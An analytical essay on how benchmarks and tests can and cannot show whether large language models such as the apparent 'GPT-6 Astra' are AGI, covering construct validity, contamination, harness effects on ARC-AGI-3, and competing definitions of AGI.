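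Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer that did the same things, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, whereas engineers built the computer. In reply to a related objection, Chen and colleagues say that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien who communicated only by radio. Maudlin's contrast is also weaker for LLMs than for most machines, since engineers didn't write their weights. But the weights come from gradient descent on human text, which is very different from evolution and directly rewards producing the sort of sentences we normally treat as signs of intelligence.

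We therefore need more behavioural evidence from an LLM than from a person before we draw the same conclusion. But some evidence is easier to get from LLMs, because researchers with access to a model's weights can run an experiment that no one can run on a person. They can replace a single idea in the model, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes as expected, and they can repeat this as often as they like.

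## What do test scores show when the mechanism is unknown?

Few people outside the AI companies can run that experiment on a leading LLM, so most people judge these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark contains a tiny sample of the tasks anyone cares about. A model's score is useful if we can use it to predict how the model will do on the rest.

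### From tested tasks to untested ones

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A spelling test of 20 words has high construct validity if children who do well on it can spell most other words too. It has much less if the teacher handed out the words a week earlier.

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way, so a teacher will notice the mistake after reading one or two.

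The paper treats each way of understanding a concept as a function that labels every possible example as right or wrong. Suppose people understand haikus in only eight ways, one of them correct. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can be enough to tell whether someone has the correct one, because each can rule out half of the remaining ways. But if a model could label 1,000 poems in any way, there would be 2^1,000 possibilities, and three correct answers would still leave 2^997.

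Real models are somewhere in between, since training favours some procedures over others. But nobody can list the ways an LLM might misunderstand haikus, so nobody knows how many questions would be enough. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid for LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand things as people do. That is slightly too strict, because an exam would also work if it happened to expose the model's own misunderstandings. But such an exam is hard to write without knowing what those misunderstandings are.

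Comparing scores from several tests can help show what the tests measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two ideas from social science. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning rise and fall together, and discriminant validity means that the pattern of correlations distinguishes those tests from tests of other abilities. Even when scores meet both conditions, two mathematics tests might agree only because both use old competition questions that the models trained on.

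### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers deal with these problems. Their team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced LLM benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78 per cent defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12 per cent, the designers chose tasks only because they were easy to obtain, and in another 27 per cent that was part of the reason. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

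These figures are rough. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

One of its examples shows why the choice of tasks matters. Students take the AIME, a US mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A student who can solve an AIME problem can usually solve the same problem with larger numbers, only more slowly. An LLM may not be able to, because it may multiply small and large numbers in different ways.

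### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple grid games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players receive no instructions, so they must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at launch.

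ARC Prize scores a level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25 per cent. Calculation between actions does not lower the score, however much the model does.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. An LLM's weights don't change while it plays a game, so its only record of the game so far is what the harness passes back to it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward notes that the model selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

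| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's performance far more than the reasoning effort did. Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

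In July, OpenAI had described the likely reason in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the official harness, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

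TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8. But the harness can't explain all of Astra's success, so TNW's headline is overstated. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's own test and still scored only 38.3 per cent. That test used different games, so the comparison is rough.

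The adapter also did not tell Astra how to play. Some harnesses do contain people's strategies, which is why ARC Prize keeps them off its official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize says its two results measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, in which the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with its own notes and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory system, using the same weights. Someone choosing between companies' models needs the first score, but the second is more informative for someone who will use Astra with that memory system.

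On its launch page, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, however, and notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations.

Astra's notes also reveal part of its method without any inspection of its weights. In one game, it recorded which points on the screen worked which controls, then listed, in order, the changes it planned to make. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, saw this as vindication, but called the robustness of the ability "THE key question". The notes are better evidence than Claude's false account of carrying the 1, because Astra wrote them to use in later moves. But we can't tell from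 them how the weights produce such notes, or whether Astra would write equally good ones for a less orderly problem.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

A model can also pass a test because it trained on the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming test, was especially vulnerable to this. Its 500 tasks come from real bugs in public software. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. But the original fixes are also public, and developers train LLMs on public code.

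*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), by OpenAI, describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name, so a working repair without them would fail.

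If no model could fairly pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had probably appeared in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

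The model still had to write code that worked, so this success combined recall with skill, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce some original repairs or the exact wording of some task descriptions. Reciting a repair doesn't prove that a model relied on it during the test, but OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had trained on.

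OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Since only about 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so faulty tasks can raise a score as well as lower it.

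### Changing the question

Researchers can separate recall from skill by changing a familiar problem. In 2024, researchers at Apple turned questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. On the resulting test, GSM-Symbolic, the models of the time did worse when the numbers changed, and much worse when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. Bean and colleagues note that models also did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that the originals had leaked into the models' training data.

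*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that newer models trained to reason in writing did better than models without such training on altered problems about what people know and believe. It argues that the earlier models already had most of the necessary skills but that odd wording could disrupt their performance. If so, failing an altered problem doesn't prove that a model had only memorised the original.

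Another approach is to ask several questions that depend on one rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) did this with visual puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "above and below". The better models were good at spatial concepts but weaker at comparing objects. The share of puzzles they solved fell steadily as each puzzle required more correct answers, and the paper concludes that they often fail to apply a rule consistently. They could still have the rule, because a model that applied it correctly 90 per cent of the time would get ten questions in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time.

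Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They asked seven LLMs to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked the models to recognise, write and edit examples of these concepts.

After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They also wrongly answered about 28 per cent of the yes-or-no questions about recognising examples, where guessing would get half wrong. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale on which guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

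The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They assume that people who can define a concept can also use it. That is plausible for haikus but less so for game theory, where a student may recite a definition and still misjudge an example. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

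*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes the word "potemkin" because GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot its own mistake, so its apparent understanding wasn't only a façade. The paper adds that behaviour alone can't show why GPT-4o chose the wrong word. The circuit for rhyming might have been missing, present but unused, used wrongly, or used correctly and then overridden.

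If the circuit is missing, the model needs more training, but if it is present and unused, a different prompt may be enough. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined a similar failure. A version of Llama identified what a character knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time, but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller on another test, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognising. The researchers tried several remedies, including prompts with step-by-step reasoning and solved examples, and partly closed the gap, which suggests that the model was already capable of some of what it had failed to do.

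### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, therefore built FrontierMath Erdős from 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he thought were important and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

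Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in only one of three, so a single attempt can understate what Astra can do.

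The two solutions are strong evidence against simple recall. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a solution to an open problem may combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Combining known techniques correctly in a new case is still generalisation, even without an important new idea.

We learn less from the failures, because a model may find an argument but be unable to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed an advanced result that Lean's library didn't yet include.

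This kind of test also becomes less useful as its problems are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI. Future models may train on those solutions, so Epoch can compare models fairly only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

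### Predicting where a model will fail

Testing can establish a good deal about a model whose internal workings are unknown. Suppose a company gives an LLM 300 invoices, chosen at random from those it receives, and the model reads them all correctly. A model that misread 1 per cent of invoices would read all 300 correctly only about 5 per cent of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent without knowing how the model reads invoices.

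That confidence applies only to invoices like those in the sample. It also doesn't help the company find the remaining errors, which could be scattered at random or include every invoice from one supplier. To predict which, the company would need to know something about the model's method.

Researchers have made at least one prediction of this kind from a model's weights. A separate program builds an LLM's list of tokens, so the list can include tokens that hardly ever occur in the training text. Training barely adjusts the numbers that represent these tokens. In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo used the weights of many models to pick out such tokens, then showed that the models often couldn't even repeat them. Ordinary tests hadn't revealed this because their questions almost never contain those tokens.

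This is a fault in how a model takes in text, not in how it solves problems. Researchers do not seem to have published a case in which they worked out how a leading LLM solves problems, used that to predict a failure that tests had missed, and confirmed the prediction. The account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows what such a prediction might look like. If a model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, its wrong answers to long sums should often still end in the right digit.

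## Which claims about AGI depend on how the model works?

A company can test how well an LLM reads its invoices without knowing how the model does it. Whether testing can also show that a model is AGI depends on what AGI means. If it means doing most paid work better than people, measuring the work is enough. If it means learning as efficiently as a person, or working in a particular way, we need to know more than the results.

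*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition. Much of the argument about whether it arrived with Astra has the same cause.

### Definitions based on performance

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). By this definition, a system that did most jobs better than people would be AGI even if it looked up every answer.

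It is difficult to decide which work to count. The forecasting report notes that the Charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value also depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If cheap LLMs drove down translators' pay, for example, translation would become a smaller part of the economy. An LLM's skill at translation would then count for less, and the model could move further from being AGI even though it hadn't changed.

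"Levels of AGI", a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, is also based on what a system can do, not the process behind it. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that it compares AI with people skilled at each task, since employers don't hire at random. A "competent AGI" would do better than half of these people at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and evaluating its own work. An "expert AGI" would do better than 90 per cent. The 2025 update put AI at "emerging AGI", the level below competent, but that was before Astra.

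### Definitions based on a range of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and working memory. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on ability tests. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and a system must score 100 per cent to be AGI.

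GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models in August 2026.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores, because strong abilities can make up for missing ones. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90 per cent, even though it would forget every new person it met. The objection matters for measuring progress, but not for deciding whether a system is AGI, since that requires full marks in everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that although the psychological theory is independent of AI, researchers had AI in mind when they chose how to adapt and weight its tests.

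Some of these scores are evidence of an ability only if the model didn't get its answers from memory. The tests of "on-the-spot reasoning", on which GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 points, are supposed to use problems that nobody could solve from learned habits alone. If GPT-5 had seen close copies of those problems in training, its answers would still be correct, but they wouldn't be evidence of this ability. The general knowledge tests, however, are supposed to measure what a model has stored.

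Google DeepMind has since moved toward a similar approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says it remains unclear how far AI systems are from matching people's cognitive abilities and proposes a framework for testing those abilities.

### Definitions based on learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can infer that they could learn other things too. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its developers can raise its skill as much as they like by writing in their own knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

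His measure has several parts, but for systems that reach the same level of skill, it comes down to an average over many tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system encountered while learning it. Priors are what the system knew about the task beforehand, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two systems become equally good at the same new game, but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that system's score is a tenth of the other's.

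ARC-AGI-3, a later version of a test in Chollet's paper, measures part of this by counting actions. With OpenAI's memory system, Astra took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people did on average, according to Live Science. But the action count leaves out what Astra had learned before it started. If we count its training as experience, we need to know how many similar games the training included, and OpenAI discloses little about its data. If we treat the trained model as the starting point, we need to know how much of the solution its weights already contained.

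People bring prior knowledge to the games too, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish for no reason, but testers know roughly what that knowledge is. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that it plays unfamiliar games efficiently, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently in Chollet's sense. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by searching the training data for similar games, without understanding the weights.

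### Definitions based on inner workings

Block denies that the lookup table is intelligent, however well it replies, because of how it works. Other people think AGI requires real understanding, which could mean either doing tasks well or understanding as humans do. Lin (2026) draws this distinction in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. He thinks LLMs can do a great deal without a human-like mind. Someone who requires a human-like mind for AGI can therefore accept all of Astra's test scores and still deny that it is AGI.

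Marcus has campaigned for years for symbolic models of the world, but *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-wrote, doesn't require symbols of any kind. In December 2025, he argued that LLMs would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised but that AGI could, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). That is a prediction about which designs will work, not a definition of AGI. If a system without symbolic models got full marks on the paper's tests, Marcus's prediction would be wrong, but the system would still be AGI by the paper's definition.

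| What defines AGI | Example | Evidence needed | Does the verdict depend on how the model works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | OpenAI's Charter; Levels of AGI | Results on a wide range of tasks, compared with people's results | No, though knowing how it works would help predict results on untested tasks |
| Range of abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten abilities, with new problems where the ability is reasoning | Partly, because a stored answer isn't evidence of reasoning |
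| Efficiency in learning | Chollet | Results on new tasks, and what the system knew beforehand | Partly, though a full record of the training data might be enough |
| Inner workings | A ban on lookup tables; human-like understanding | What produces the behaviour | Yes |

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at Astra's launch, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He doesn't seem to have defined AGI, but he stressed how well Astra uses a computer to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages.

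This fits what he said earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as expecting an AGI that would still be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This defines AGI by performance, so anyone with access to Astra can test whether it meets the definition.

The results so far are mixed. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks across several applications, by OpenAI's own figures. Live Science reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below its predecessor on a test of tasks from 44 occupations. Unless people also fail most of the AutomationBench tasks, it is hard to see how Astra can do "almost any" task on a computer. Discovering how Astra works would not change these scores. It could only help us predict how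 well Astra would use software it has not been tested on.

On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were coming (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to Expansión, he did not define AGI, so it is impossible to say what evidence would count against his claim. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that he had called the term effectively meaningless not long before the post. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

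Huang did have a definition in March, when he first said "We've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). According to R&D World, an AI agent would meet it by creating an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. To apply this definition, we need to know only what the app was worth, and nothing about the agent's weights. But one successful app wouldn't show that the agent has the breadth of human ability, and its success might be due to luck.

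The research firm Forrester agrees with Huang, but it defines AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes AGI as software that pursues goals in many domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester thinks Astra only just qualifies, partly because it doesn't retain what it learns after a session ends. However, the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI requires only that a system work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. Many people wouldn't call such a system general.

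### What Marcus and Pachocki claimed

Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He thinks Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Forrester objects that several of these criteria describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The objection is reasonable because a system could match a well-educated adult in every ability and still fail a test that few adults would pass.

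Neither the ten criteria nor *A Definition of AGI* requires anyone to look inside Astra. Marcus's doubts about its workings matter instead to his launch-day prediction that Astra would do best in areas where answers can be checked and would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He would have reason to expect fewer problems if researchers found that Astra tracks the state of a grid game with a procedure it also uses to plan a building project, and more if the procedure worked only for grids.

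Pachocki didn't call Astra AGI in his essay, which he published three days after the launch. He lists "a personal AGI" for everyone among the goals OpenAI is still working towards. He writes that machine intelligence is starting to exceed people's in transformative ways, but that the two aren't directly comparable. He adds that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, because it only has to surpass enough of them. On this view, whether Astra is AGI isn't the most important thing to know about it.

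He also says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable its models are. Of all the claims made about Astra that week, these two would change the most if people understood how it works. If OpenAI's chief scientist has no such theory, Brockman's confidence about untested tasks has to come from test results and experience with earlier models.

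### "Nobody knows how it works, so it may be AGI"

The claim that a model might be AGI because nobody understands how it works is true if it means only that we can't rule AGI out. It is a reason to think the model is more likely to be AGI only if models that nobody understands are more likely to be AGI than models that people do understand.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new LLM is AGI, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that nobody can fully explain how it works. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by the probability of learning this if the model is AGI, divided by the probability of learning it if the model isn't. Nobody can fully explain any LLM, even GPT-J, which gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, and her odds stay at 1 to 9.

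Alice should raise her estimate if the model solves problems unlike any in its training data, but her reason would be the model's success, not people's ignorance of how it works.

### "It is only statistics, so it is not AGI"

The missing premise is that nothing statistical can have the abilities AGI requires. Guest and colleagues claim that neural networks can provide only correlations, which would support this premise, but they don't show that the claim is true of trained models.

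Lin thinks people who call LLMs "just autocomplete" confuse how developers train a model with what the finished system does. A commercial product combines the model with tools, stored documents and rules for choosing its outputs. If the model outputs a request to search a database, the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model still predicts the next token at each step, but the whole system can look up a fact that isn't in the weights or run a program to check a sum.

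Someone could defend the premise by defining AGI to exclude statistical systems. They would then have to explain why its method should disqualify a machine that could do everything a well-educated adult can do. They could instead predict that statistical systems will always break down in unfamiliar conditions. This prediction is more interesting, but they would have to specify the conditions before anyone could test it.

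### "It passes the tests, so it is AGI"

This argument works only if the tests are a fair sample of everything the definition covers. Suppose AGI required handling 1,000 kinds of task, and a model failed at 50 of them. If testers chose 30 kinds at random, the model would have about a 21 per cent chance of passing them all (0.95^30). Passing 30 tests would therefore be weak evidence that it could handle all 1,000.

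Real tests mostly cover tasks that are easy to mark, so they aren't a random sample either. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Marcus, one of OpenAI's best-known critics, expects the same pattern. We should therefore expect models to do worse on the rest of the tasks than on the tests, though we don't know how much worse.

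Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. A good set of tests could cover more kinds of task. But more tests wouldn't be enough for someone whose definition of AGI rules out certain inner workings, such as those of Block's lookup table.

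### "Nobody knows how it works, so nobody can say"

By most definitions, tests of what a model can do are enough to show whether it is AGI, especially when it isn't. This contradicts the missing premise here, that only a model's inner workings could settle the matter. GPT-5 wasn't AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because it scored zero for storing new memories, and finding that out didn't require inspecting its weights. Walsh confidently predicted that Astra would fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. One confirmed failure of that kind would show that Astra hasn't matched every human cognitive ability.

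It is much harder to show that a model is AGI than to show that it isn't. If a definition requires many abilities, there must be evidence that the model has all of them, but one missing ability is enough to rule it out. This often makes the sceptics' case easier, as long as they point to actual failures and not just to what nobody knows.

Rebecca Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. This is a good reason to reject Huang's announcement as it stands, but not to conclude that Astra falls short, since a vague standard can't show that either. Once someone chooses a definition, the question is often easier to answer.

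### When the method matters

OpenAI says that Astra can draft a US tax return from a W-2, the form on which employers report wages. If an accountant checks 300 of its drafts for last year and finds no mistakes, Astra's method hardly matters for similar returns from the same year, as with the invoices.

Suppose Congress changes one of the deductions. If Astra has a general procedure for applying written rules, the accountant can give it the new law and expect correct drafts. If it relies on stored patterns, it may keep using the old deduction even when given the new law. Last year's 300 correct drafts don't show which of these is true. An optimist who cites them to predict that Astra will cope would be assuming that it has the general procedure, and a sceptic who predicts that it won't would be assuming that it has only memorised tax forms.

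Astra might also rely on memory for only part of the task, as LLMs seem to do when they add. It might then apply most new rules correctly but make mistakes when a new rule closely resembles an old one. To predict those mistakes, the accountant would need to know which parts of the task Astra handles from memory, not just whether it memorises.

Once the law has changed, the accountant can check another 300 drafts, and Astra's method will again matter less. But some situations, such as a financial crisis unlike any on record, are too rare or too sudden for anyone to collect a sample in advance. To predict how a model would behave in one, people have to rely much more on what they know or assume about how the model works.
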